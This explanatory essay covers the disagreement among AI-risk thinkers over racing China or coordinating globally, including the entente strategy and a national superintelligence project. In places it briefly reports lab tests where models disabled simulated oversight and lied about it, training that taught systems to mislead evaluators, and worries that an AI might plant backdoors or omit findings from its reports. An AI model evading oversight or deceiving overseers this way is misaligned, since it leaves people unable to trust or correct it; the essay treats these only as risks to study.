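# Racing China or coordinating globally: a split among people worried about AI risk

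## What the two camps agree on and where they part

People who agree that advanced artificial intelligence could be catastrophic are divided over whether to race China or coordinate with it. Some want the United States and other democracies to gain a lead in AI and use it to make the technology safe. Others think a race ends badly whoever wins, and want an agreement that includes China. Both groups belong to the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, campaigners, funders and company staff.

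### How developers build frontier AI

"Frontier AI" is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, which can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. Each is built around a neural network, a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Programmers show the network examples instead of writing rules for it to follow. A training procedure slightly adjusts the weights after each mistake until the network has learned the patterns in the data.

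This takes a lot of compute, meaning the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the stages in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that received comments from advisers nominated by more than 30 countries, including China. Pre-training comes first and needs the most compute, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the result, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Compute also matters once the system is in use, because recent models do better on hard problems when they have more of it to work through intermediate steps. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

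Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, says that compute is the most important ingredient of frontier AI and that democracies have a substantial lead in it. That is why arguments about China so often turn to export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment abroad.

### Alignment and loss of control

Nobody can fully predict how a trained network will behave, because its behaviour isn't written down in advance. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it could get away with doing otherwise. Bengio and colleagues give examples of alignment failing. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, and nothing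 in its training had distinguished that from collecting the coin. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate.

Errors like these do little harm while people can see them. People worry more about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, because they could not check much of what such a system did. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human wishes in ways people can no longer stop or reverse. According to Bengio and colleagues, this would require systems that are able to undermine human control and inclined to do so, and people would have to deploy them somewhere they could do the damage. Crude versions of this behaviour have appeared in laboratory tests, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled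 simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Some experts regard human extinction as plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not cause loss of control, partly because AI agents failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. The point about long tasks soon became outdated. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of task a model can complete, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, cites that result and estimates that such task lengths double roughly every four months.

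### Why a small lead could matter

In this dispute, a lead is the time the second-place developer or country would need to reach the leader's present capability. A six-month lead matters little in most industries, but it may matter more in AI because AI can do AI research. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help.

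Anthropic says that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but its internal figures suggest that the company is partway there. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much with the newest model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a standard exercise, Mythos Preview made the code that trains a small model run about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times faster. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the measurements cover carrying out research much better than choosing what to research, which people still do better than AI.

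If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead in the race could become a large one. Suppose two developers progress at the same pace, one six months behind the other, and AI makes research four times faster once it reaches a certain level of capability. In the six months the follower needs to reach that level, the leader makes two years' worth of progress at the old pace. The lead in time is still six months, but the gap in capability is four times what it was. If the speed-up keeps growing with capability, the gap grows too, and an advantage that looks trivial now could decide an economic or military contest.

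It might not work out that way. Speeding up one part of a process tends to move the bottleneck elsewhere. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and chips or electricity could be next. Followers can also copy a stronger model by training their own on its outputs, a method called distillation, which can be far cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. The word "lead" is also vague. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage in models turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

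### What both camps accept

Both camps think the technology may come soon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years ago models could hardly write a sensible line of code and now write most of the software at the big AI developers. People who want to stop the race cite similar progress as their reason for urgency.

They also agree that the result could be catastrophic. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, the signatories included Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who were all building the technology, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

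Neither camp wants an authoritarian government to have a monopoly on powerful AI. Anthropic emphasizes this concern, arguing that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules for everyone else. Opponents of racing also fear tyranny, although many fear it from any winner. Bauschard, who finds much of the case for racing unproven, still grants that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough capability to deter aggression.

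### Two dangers and two remedies

Put simply, the two camps disagree about whether the greater danger is that people lose control of AI or that the democracies lose the race to China. The proposed remedies are a lead over China and an international agreement on AI.

Most of those who favour a lead take loss of control seriously, and they think a developer who is comfortably ahead would have time to stop and test. This is part of the reasoning behind the entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies gains an advantage in powerful AI, denies rivals key inputs and then offers others terms for joining. Most of those who favour an agreement also have a low opinion of the Chinese government. But they doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence built in a hurry, so they see the competition as a suicide race, which every side loses no matter who finishes first.

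The ranking depends on the factual question of how much it matters who builds the AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the chance of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed. If he is right, it matters a lot that a careful developer gets there first. If no developer can solve alignment in the time available, a developer's care makes no difference to the outcome, and only stopping helps.

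The remedies also conflict. A country that slows down loses some of its lead unless its rival slows down too, and Anthropic warns that whoever continues during a pause "could inherit the lead". But hurrying to protect the lead leaves less time for alignment and gives the rival a reason to hurry. So even someone who takes both dangers seriously may have to choose which one to accept more of.

### Tegmark's two camps

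In October 2025 Max Tegmark asked his colleagues to make that choice openly, in a post titled *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Camp A, as he describes it, wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and conclude that their own company or country should build it first. Members of Camp B oppose racing at all because they think superintelligence would be uncontrollable or would bring extinction, disempowerment or "1984".

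Tegmark's dividing line was a public statement issued that same month. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. He wrote that he had offered it to the chief executive of every American frontier AI company and that none had signed. But he did not think a person's employer determined which camp they were in. Someone at a leading company had told him that only fear for their career kept them from signing.

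Tegmark was campaigning for the statement, and his labels suit his side. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply posted within days, called the framing counterproductive, although it came from a self-described alignment pessimist who was moving into work on coordination. It divides the work by plan instead of by camp. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make the transition go well even if the race cannot be stopped. Which plan people choose depends on how hard they think alignment is compared with getting a deal, and a person can support both. The reply adds that far more money seems to go to Plan 2, so even someone who has more hope for Plan 2 might think an extra dollar or year of work would do more good on Plan 1.

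One commenter in the discussion underneath saw a direct trade-off between the plans, because people who are not trying to stop the race, and who trust their own side to be careful, have a motive to run faster. Another listed reasons why people who know the case for danger still hesitate over a pause. A pause might become less stable the longer it lasted, or need a bureaucracy that made sensible AI development harder. World leaders might also refuse to act until they had seen frightening demonstrations. In that case, it could be better to build the systems that provide them, rally governments, and then use the lead to work on safety, a plan that starts with Camp A's approach and ends with Camp B's.

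Amodei has become hard to place as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that not building AI could leave it in authoritarian hands and that building it too fast is reckless. He calls for deliberately slowing capability gains, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic had written in June that it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Amodei believes in democratic leadership but also wants a slowdown and would join a conditional pause, so he belongs to neither of Tegmark's camps.

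### The other quarrel about China

A separate argument about China uses much of the same vocabulary, but its most vocal participants do not believe AI will cause a catastrophe. Justen traces them from the "effective accelerationists", who emerged online in late 2022 and regarded catastrophic risk as a doomsday fantasy, to what he calls the Tech Right, which includes the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. They want fast AI development, little regulation and American dominance of the market.

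Readers can't tell the two quarrels apart by the slogan "beat China," which Justen shows people using to support opposite policies. To beat China, AI safety advocates and traditional security hawks want strict export controls, while the Tech Right wants to sell chips freely so that other countries build on American technology. On domestic rules, safety advocates say regulation builds trust and speeds adoption, and their opponents say companies will win if the government leaves them alone.

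The same confusion surrounds complaints about slowing down. When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Leavy (2026) objected in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that it would help Beijing. Someone deeply worried about AI could raise that objection too, and Anthropic says that a slowdown which lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. But people in AI safety who defend keeping a lead want it for the time it gives them to get alignment right, while people who see no danger in the technology want it for the sales and military power it brings.

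## The entente strategy: a lead held by democracies

Amodei set out the best-known plan for a democratic lead in a paragraph of *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about how AI could improve health and prosperity. He published it almost two years before he called for pacing.

Amodei was less hopeful about peace and freedom. He saw no strong reason to think AI would advance democracy as it would advance medicine, and he thought better propaganda and surveillance might well help autocrats. He therefore wanted democracies to have the upper hand when "powerful AI" arrived. He uses that term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times faster than a person, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system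 would fall short of superintelligence, though it might soon lead to it. The entente strategy was his "current guess" at how democracies could gain the upper hand.

### Where the name comes from

Amodei credits the name to RAND, an American research institute best known for its work on defence, and says in a footnote that "entente strategy" is the title of a forthcoming RAND paper with roughly the same plan. RAND does not seem to have published a paper under that title, so Amodei's paragraph has become the standard statement of the plan. But Tegmark, who attacks the plan as a suicide race in *The Hopium Wars*, also attributes it to RAND.

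The closest published parallel came two months after the essay. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged the United States to work with allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Jason Matheny of RAND was one of its four authors, and he and Cuéllar later commented on drafts of an essay in which Amodei restated the strategy.

RAND's other researchers have not united behind the entente strategy. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, set out six archetypal strategies and look for early steps that would make sense under any of them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster, whatever course the technology takes, on the way to artificial general intelligence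 (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Their strategy is explicitly not a plan for winning.

The idea of trading access to a technology for good behaviour is much older. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) had already proposed that the United States and its allies use their lead in AI for global security and prosperity. It followed the model of President Eisenhower's December 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which he drew on the American lead in nuclear technology to promise peaceful uses and limits on the dangers. Amodei makes the same comparison.

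### From chips to a bargain

The strategy starts with coalition members securing their own supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, and blocking or delaying their adversaries' access to both. The United States can't do this alone, because companies in allied countries make some of the essential machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the Trump administration began working with the Netherlands in 2018 to keep those machines out of China, and the two countries reached a wider agreement with Japan in 2023.

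With the supply secured, the coalition scales quickly by putting more and more compute into training. Its rivals are short of chips, so they gain less from the same effort and the gap widens. The coalition then uses its AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI for countries that support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become more isolated, until they are better off accepting too. They would give up competing with the democracies, and in return they would share in the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy.

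Amodei hoped the outcome would be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union broke up, with democracies permanently in the stronger position. He also wanted to reach people living under autocracies. Democracies could offer AI services that censors cannot block, and dissidents could carry an AI adviser with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down the Milošević government in Serbia. That ambition makes the last step of the bargain harder, because an authoritarian government would have to accept help from a coalition that hopes to loosen its hold on power.

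### What changed in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei gave the lead a new purpose. In 2024 he had valued it for military strength and bargaining power. Now he argued that withholding chips would slow the autocracies by a few years, and that democracies could "spend" this buffer on building powerful AI more carefully. He thought the delay could last no longer than that, since China would eventually make its own chips. He ruled out stopping altogether because he saw no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop too.

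He also ranked the actors he feared. The Chinese Communist Party came first, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI came second, ahead of other undemocratic countries with large datacentres and of AI companies like his own. So the essay limits the coalition's own members, which the original plan did not. It says democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

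By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the coalition looked more like a treaty organisation. Members would share chips freely, agree on compatible safety tests and defend one another with AI-run cyberdefences and drones. They would align their rules for approving medicines so that AI-designed drugs reached patients sooner, and support one another's economies if AI destroyed jobs. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression at home.

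The terms of entry also became looser. In 2024 a country earned its share by supporting a campaign for democracy. In the June version the coalition starts with democracies and gradually admits countries that are "less naturally aligned" but will meet its standards. Amodei also became less sure that the whole world would join. He still hoped it would, but he now allowed that some regimes never would and that the coalition would have to contain and outcompete them.

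### The argument in five premises

Amodei does not lay the argument out formally, but it depends on five claims:

1. Powerful AI gives its holder a decisive advantage over countries that lack it.
2. An authoritarian holder would be much worse than a democratic one.
3. Democracies can gain the lead and keep it.
4. The lead leaves time to make AI safe.
5. The democracies will use the lead to widen their coalition.

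The first two are reasons to care who gets there first. But someone could accept both and still reject the strategy, because they think the lead is unattainable or expect the leaders to waste it.

### Would powerful AI be decisive?

Amodei imagines a virtual nation of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and so on. He thinks an army three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

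The strongest version of this claim is that AI could provide a "decisive strategic advantage", a phrase the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2014 for a technological lead large enough to allow world domination. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that people who favour racing seldom use the phrase, and treats Amodei's "robust military superiority" as a related idea. Even people who worry about AI complain that hardly anyone has examined the concept properly, and *China won't win the AI race* describes most people who discuss it as "utterly vibing".

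Bauschard calls Amodei's version "an incomplete link chain" because it omits the manufacturing, energy and alliances that military power also depends on. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories and hospitals. Bauschard would count a lead as strategic only if it changed what one side could do to the other. His example is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect or counter.

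Other China-watchers have similar doubts. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that once good models are cheap, the advantage goes to whoever uses them most effectively. It cites ByteDance's Doubao chatbot, which has passed 100 million daily users, and Alibaba's Qwen models, which have been downloaded more than 700 million times. *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that leading powers will still depend on other countries for resources, which makes it harder to turn an advantage in AI into dominance.

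Amodei answers that AI would also help with the missing links, by designing better drones and speeding up their manufacture, and that only a country with comparable AI could hope to counter them. He also fears that recursive self-improvement would make the leader hard to catch. Nuclear weapons might not restore the balance, because powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda without any single moment that clearly justified a nuclear response. Amodei admits that all of this may be infeasible, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

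This is a good reason not to let an authoritarian rival get far ahead, but a weaker reason to expect that a coalition could dictate terms to the rest of the world. If Bauschard is right that a modest lead in models rarely amounts to domination, a Chinese lead is less frightening and a democratic lead is less useful. The strategy needs an advantage big enough to change a nuclear-armed government's mind, and a few months' lead on benchmarks would not provide that.

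### Would a democracy be a safer holder?

Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei fears an authoritarian lead mainly because he thinks AI would remove this limit. A government could read every message, pick out the disloyal and send drones after them without needing its soldiers' consent. Even if several powers held each other in check, each could repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI to defend itself with.

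The same machinery would work in a democracy. *China won't win the AI race* raises the possibility that the United States could become authoritarian, through its existing government or a coup. Critics have also questioned Anthropic's position. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, they point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps American immigration authorities track migrants.

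Amodei accepts much of this. He warns that a small group could use AI to get around the safeguards that stop a democracy from turning its army and intelligence services on its own citizens, and that some democracies are already letting those safeguards erode. He compares an armed democracy to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. In January he declared domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda off limits. In June he proposed specific rules:

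- Autonomous weapons should answer to courts and legislatures as well as to commanders, perhaps with an off switch in the hands of a legal panel.
- Governments should not use fully autonomous weapons at home.
- Agencies should no longer be able to get around privacy protections by buying Americans' personal data in bulk.
- Anyone facing government action should have access to AI as capable as the government's.

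The claim that democracies are safer holders of the lead is comparative, so it can be true even if democracies misbehave a good deal. Courts, elections and a free press make abuse less likely than it is under one-party rule. But the strategy would give the most powerful member of the coalition an unprecedented military tool within a few years, and most of the rules for restraining its use are still proposals. Amodei himself complains that Congress can take several years to act, by which time AI has been transformed. The weapons could easily arrive before the rules do, and their use would then depend heavily on the character of whichever administration was in office.

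### Can democracies get the lead and keep it?

Amodei's argument here depends on chips, which he calls the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. He believes China is several years behind in making advanced chips in large numbers, and that the critical period for building powerful AI will probably fall within those years.

AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* looks at models rather than chips and concludes that a sustained and decisive American lead seems unlikely, because Chinese developers tend to trail the Americans by only months, at a fraction of the cost. Both descriptions can be true, since a country can be years behind in making chips while its developers stay close behind in models by using imported or stockpiled hardware and copying what works. Amodei's premise requires the chip shortage to matter more as training grows, before China solves it.

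The coalition also has to hold together. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that no single Western market is big enough to sustain the advantage, so allies would have to pool their demand and production to reach "China scale". Cooperation on chip controls is also not wholly voluntary. Amodei praises the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, as a good first step. CNAS explains that it would require allies to align their export controls with America's or face unilateral American action. A coalition that starts by threatening its own members may still control the supply chain, but the threat fits poorly with Amodei's promise that each country would keep full authority over its own affairs.

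China might also act before the American advantage became permanent. According to a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which Bauschard cites, Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort if it believed American companies were close to AGI. The more successful the entente looked, the stronger this motive would be. Amodei wants to help Taiwan defend itself, particularly against cyberattacks. That might make an attack less likely to succeed, but it would not remove China's motive for one.

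Defenders of the strategy can reply that it never required a permanent lead. When Amodei first described it, he asked for a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one". A temporary lead is easier to believe in, but the coalition would have to do everything it hopes to do with that lead before losing it.

After Anthropic repeated in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compared the company's position to religious dogma and accused Anthropic of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

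### Does the lead buy safety?

The buffer in the January essay addresses an obvious complaint about the 2024 plan, which called for democracies to scale quickly without specifying when they should slow down. Ordinary safety rules would use up very little of that buffer. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) assumes that America has a tenfold advantage in compute and that safety laws would add 1–2% to the cost of training. An American company that could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best could then still train one about 9.8 times bigger. This calculation covers only routine rules, and holding back a finished system for a year because nobody understands its behaviour would shorten the lead by a year.

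Amodei is fairly optimistic about what a few years could achieve. He rejects the argument that training inevitably makes AI seek power, partly because models seem to pick up a range of humanlike characters from their training data instead of pursuing one goal single-mindedly. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but treating it as an obedient instrument of the state when he writes about China. This criticism is only partly fair, because Bauschard himself quotes a passage in which Amodei predicts that Chinese projects would run serious alignment risks, and presents military domination as the danger if they avoid alignment failures. But the criticism does show how much the entente strategy depends on solving alignment, since a coalition that cannot control its AI cannot use it to pressure rivals or reward cooperation.

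American companies also might not use the buffer to slow down, because they are racing each other as well as China, and a company that pauses alone loses customers to its competitors. Amodei's solution is a common legal framework for all of them. In June he proposed that independent testers examine every frontier model and that governments be able to block dangerous ones. In January he had written that American policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation because there was so much money to be made. Without binding rules, American companies would use China's delay to keep racing each other.

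### Would the coalition open up?

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an article for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) supports Amodei's call for binding regulation but objects to his plan for the rest of the world. Ryan argues that an engineered disease would spread across the coalition's border, and that an out-of-control AI system would threaten members and non-members alike. To check that everyone is behaving safely, inspectors need access to the countries where the risks are, including those the coalition distrusts. Those countries are more likely to follow rules they helped to write.

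Ryan uses Amodei's nuclear analogy to argue against him. The nuclear age produced alliances, but also the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which were meant for rivals as well as friends. Ryan wants the United Nations General Assembly to start work on verification before the next big advance in AI. He would give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks a central role in setting standards, and would let a body broader than any one coalition restrict the most dangerous systems. He complains that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan mainly as recipients of benefits.

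Ryan concedes that inspection is hard. In 2001 the United States walked away from a decade of negotiations on how to verify the ban on biological weapons. He sees the difficulty as a reason to start early. Amodei is more pessimistic. He describes himself as a sceptic about most international cooperation on AI, though he thinks a joint effort against biological weapons has some chance because dictators fear bioterrorism too. His coalition could begin without waiting for China, and the June version would admit countries that are not democracies. For a while, chip controls could stand in for inspections, because a country without enough chips can't build the most dangerous systems. But if Amodei is right that the controls will work for only a few years, the coalition will eventually face a capable rival whose laboratories it cannot inspect.

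The remaining difficulty is that this rival may never accept the bargain. Writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argue that the only lasting way to win a military race in AI is to disable the competitor permanently. That would mean either conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research and monitoring it continually, or threatening it with annihilation until it submitted. Amodei instead writes of containing the holdouts, but he expects his main tool for this, denying them chips, to stop being effective within a few years.

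## A national project that wins first and then bars others from superintelligence

Amodei wanted only to contain the countries that refused the coalition's terms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former alignment researcher at OpenAI, had already described a more forceful plan. In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published online in June 2024, he predicts that the American government will take charge of building superintelligence. He wants the government to win the race and then stop other countries from building their own, by enforcing nonproliferation rules modeled on those for nuclear weapons.

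Aschenbrenner worries more about new weapons, destructive wars and dictators whose rule becomes permanent than about misaligned AI. But in the essay *Superalignment*, he writes that nobody yet knows how to control AI much smarter than its makers, and that failure could be catastrophic. In *Parting Thoughts*, he rejects a pause because he thinks liberty would not survive if Xi Jinping got AGI first.

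### Why he expects the government to step in

Aschenbrenner presents the national project mainly as a forecast. In *The Project* he compares the present to February 2020, when he could see Covid coming and hardly anyone else took it seriously. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expects frightening demonstrations of AI, such as a system that hacks critical infrastructure by itself, to change minds in a similar way, and he expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028.

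Aschenbrenner imagines the national project as something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the big cloud providers. The companies would join more or less voluntarily, so the project might not involve nationalisation. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner usually opposes heavy government involvement in technology, but he thinks private companies can't protect superintelligence from spies. Anyone who copies a finished model's weights has the model. A security expert told him that China could probably steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority, even after a private company's crash programme to improve security. Aschenbrenner also doesn't want a chief executive or a non-profit board to have sole command of what he considers a weapon. He doubts that competing companies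 would all agree to slow down at a dangerous moment, whereas a single national project could decide to.

### Why the lead should be years long

Much of the case for the project depends on the size of its lead. Aschenbrenner expects very rapid progress once AI takes over AI research, and thinks the project might have to pause for six months during that period to work on alignment. A project with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead after the pause, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so it would probably never pause. In *Lock Down the Labs* he says a lead of one to two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety, and a lead of one to two months leaves none. A longer lead would also give the project time to build defences against new weapons, and the people in charge time to think.

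Theft could quickly wipe out such a lead. Aschenbrenner worries most that China will steal an AI system capable of doing AI research just before progress takes off, then use it to do the same research with less caution. He admits that strict security would slow American companies down, but he would rather they move at 90% of full speed and keep all their secrets than move at full speed and share everything with China.

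### The offer to the losers

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner proposes that America offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that America will win. America would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, stay out of their internal affairs and promise not to use the technology offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI they deploy, and accept limits on uses with military value. Close allies would get a better deal, modelled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their work on the atomic bomb and agreed not to use it without each other's consent.

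Aschenbrenner wouldn't make the offer earlier because he thinks an agreement between evenly matched rivals would collapse. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat who built a few more would have gained little. If both had gone down to zero, whoever rebuilt first would have dominated the other. He thinks an AI treaty would be like disarming to zero, because a few months of secret work could be decisive. After a clear American victory, a cheat would be too far behind to catch up.

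He also says that offering peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for nonproliferation, backed by American military power, is the only approach shown to work. The history supports him less than he suggests. America had a nuclear monopoly for four years but did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, five countries had nuclear weapons, including China, and the treaty did not require them to disarm immediately. So the precedent shows that rival powers can bar weaker countries from a weapon, but not that a winner can bar its main rival.

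### Gladstone's version

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) looked at what it would take to run such a project. They work at Gladstone AI, which studies AI and national security, and spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and datacentre builders.

Like Aschenbrenner, they want a large American lead, but they think there is no lead to protect until the AI companies are secure. They believe Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all of them, so an American breakthrough might help the Chinese military before it helped the American one. They would first delay China's progress and secure American research, and only then push towards superintelligence. The project would run offensive operations against rivals from its first day. The Department of Energy might oversee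 it, but companies would do most of the daily work, because even many officials doubted that the government could.

Harris and Harris also give more weight to the possibility that nobody can control a superintelligence. They discussed this with 12 current or former researchers at frontier companies, whose typical estimates of the chance of losing control ranged from 10% to 80%. These private conversations show that some of the people building the technology are seriously worried, though they can't measure the risk itself. So the project would develop the narrowest tools that could give America a lasting advantage, and hold off on general superintelligence until it was confident it could control it. Better intelligence about China might even give America "the choice not to build superintelligence at all". In that case the government would be trying to prevent superintelligence everywhere,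 including in America.

### Enforcing the ban

Neither plan explains in detail how the winner would stop everyone else. Judging by the nuclear model, the winner would look for rival projects, restrict their access to chips, send inspectors, reward countries that complied and, if those measures failed, use sabotage or force.

Finding a large project should be fairly easy. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that America could not hide the energy use of its superintelligence project, and China would presumably have the same problem. Satellites and ordinary spies could find such a project without help from a superintelligence. But small projects would become more dangerous each year. Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result roughly threefold a year. At that rate, work that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 1,000 in four years, and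 someone who stole finished weights could skip the training. Eventually the winner would have to search the world for modest computing sites, and would probably want AI to do it. People could check the sites the AI reported but might never learn about any it left out on purpose.

America could also restrict chips without superintelligence, though it would need help from the other countries in the supply chain, which is why Aschenbrenner wants Japan and South Korea in the inner coalition. But he did not expect a shortage of chips to stop China. In 2024 he thought Chinese chips cost only two or three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, and that electricity supply, which China is good at expanding, would be the tighter constraint. To make the ban permanent, America would need some control over factories inside China.

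Inspectors could count the chips in a datacentre, but they would also need to know what the chips were doing. In 2025 Harris and Harris thought that tamper-proof monitoring and remote shut-down were still years away, though they hoped AI could speed up the work. The winner would then need a superintelligence it could trust, because if one designed the monitoring devices, American engineers might be unable to tell whether it had built in a backdoor for itself. China would also suspect America of having built a backdoor into the devices.

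Sharing the benefits raises a similar problem. America could do this without sharing the ability to build superintelligence by keeping the weights at home and giving other countries access over a network. Those countries would then run parts of their economies on a system that America could switch off. If the system were secretly misaligned, it would also have a foothold in every country that accepted the deal.

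If China refused, or agreed and then cheated, America would have to use sabotage or force. Intelligence agencies can already hack a datacentre, but forcing a nuclear power to give up a whole technology would take a far greater advantage, which Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide. Like Amodei, he thinks it could find nuclear submarines. He also suggests swarms of tiny drones that could disable nuclear forces on the ground, and thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He would reduce the danger by keeping the superintelligence in an isolated facility and deploying only the more limited weapons it invented. That would help, but people would still have to judge designs they might not understand, and a single mistake could start a nuclear war. Harris and Harris say AI-powered tools for denying rivals the technology are useless if they behave unpredictably. They also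 warn that planting backdoors in a rival's models could cause a loss of control.

America could begin enforcing the ban with satellites, spies and export controls. But to enforce it against an unwilling China, America would need weapons that only a superintelligence could design, so it would have to solve alignment before it could rely on the ban for safety.

### Solving alignment within the lead

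Aschenbrenner thinks this is possible, although he calls his plan "muddling through". People with AI assistants would first align systems somewhat smarter than themselves. Millions of copies of those systems would then work out how to align their successors. He thinks going from roughly human-level AI to vastly smarter AI could take less than a year. By the end, he thinks, people would have to rely on the AI's own account of what it was doing. He admits that alignment research might fall behind, because it is harder to measure than research that makes AI more capable.

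A two-year lead would help if alignment mostly needs more time, but it would help little if researchers can't tell whether they have succeeded, because a dishonest system and an aligned one might produce the same reassuring results. Harris and Harris reply that the project should be able to stop. They would require several leaders, each responsible for a different concern such as security or control, to approve the riskiest training runs, and they would protect researchers who raised the alarm. But stopping uses up the lead unless China is stopped too, so the project could rely on pausing only while the campaign against China was working.

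### The months before victory

Like the entente strategy, a national project would give China a motive to attack early. Aschenbrenner says in a footnote that the likely targets are the leader's datacentres, which rivals would have only a limited time to disable. Harris and Harris describe attacks costing about $20,000 that could knock out a multibillion-dollar facility for six months, and say the struggle could in principle escalate to nuclear war. Some strategists would use a standing threat of sabotage to deter anyone from trying to win.

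Deogin (2024) argues in *Against Aschenbrenner* that if superintelligence can defeat a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear power that expects a rival to build it has reason to strike first. America could avoid this only by finishing before its rivals noticed, which is unlikely for such a large project. And if China did fail to notice, America would have much less need to race it.

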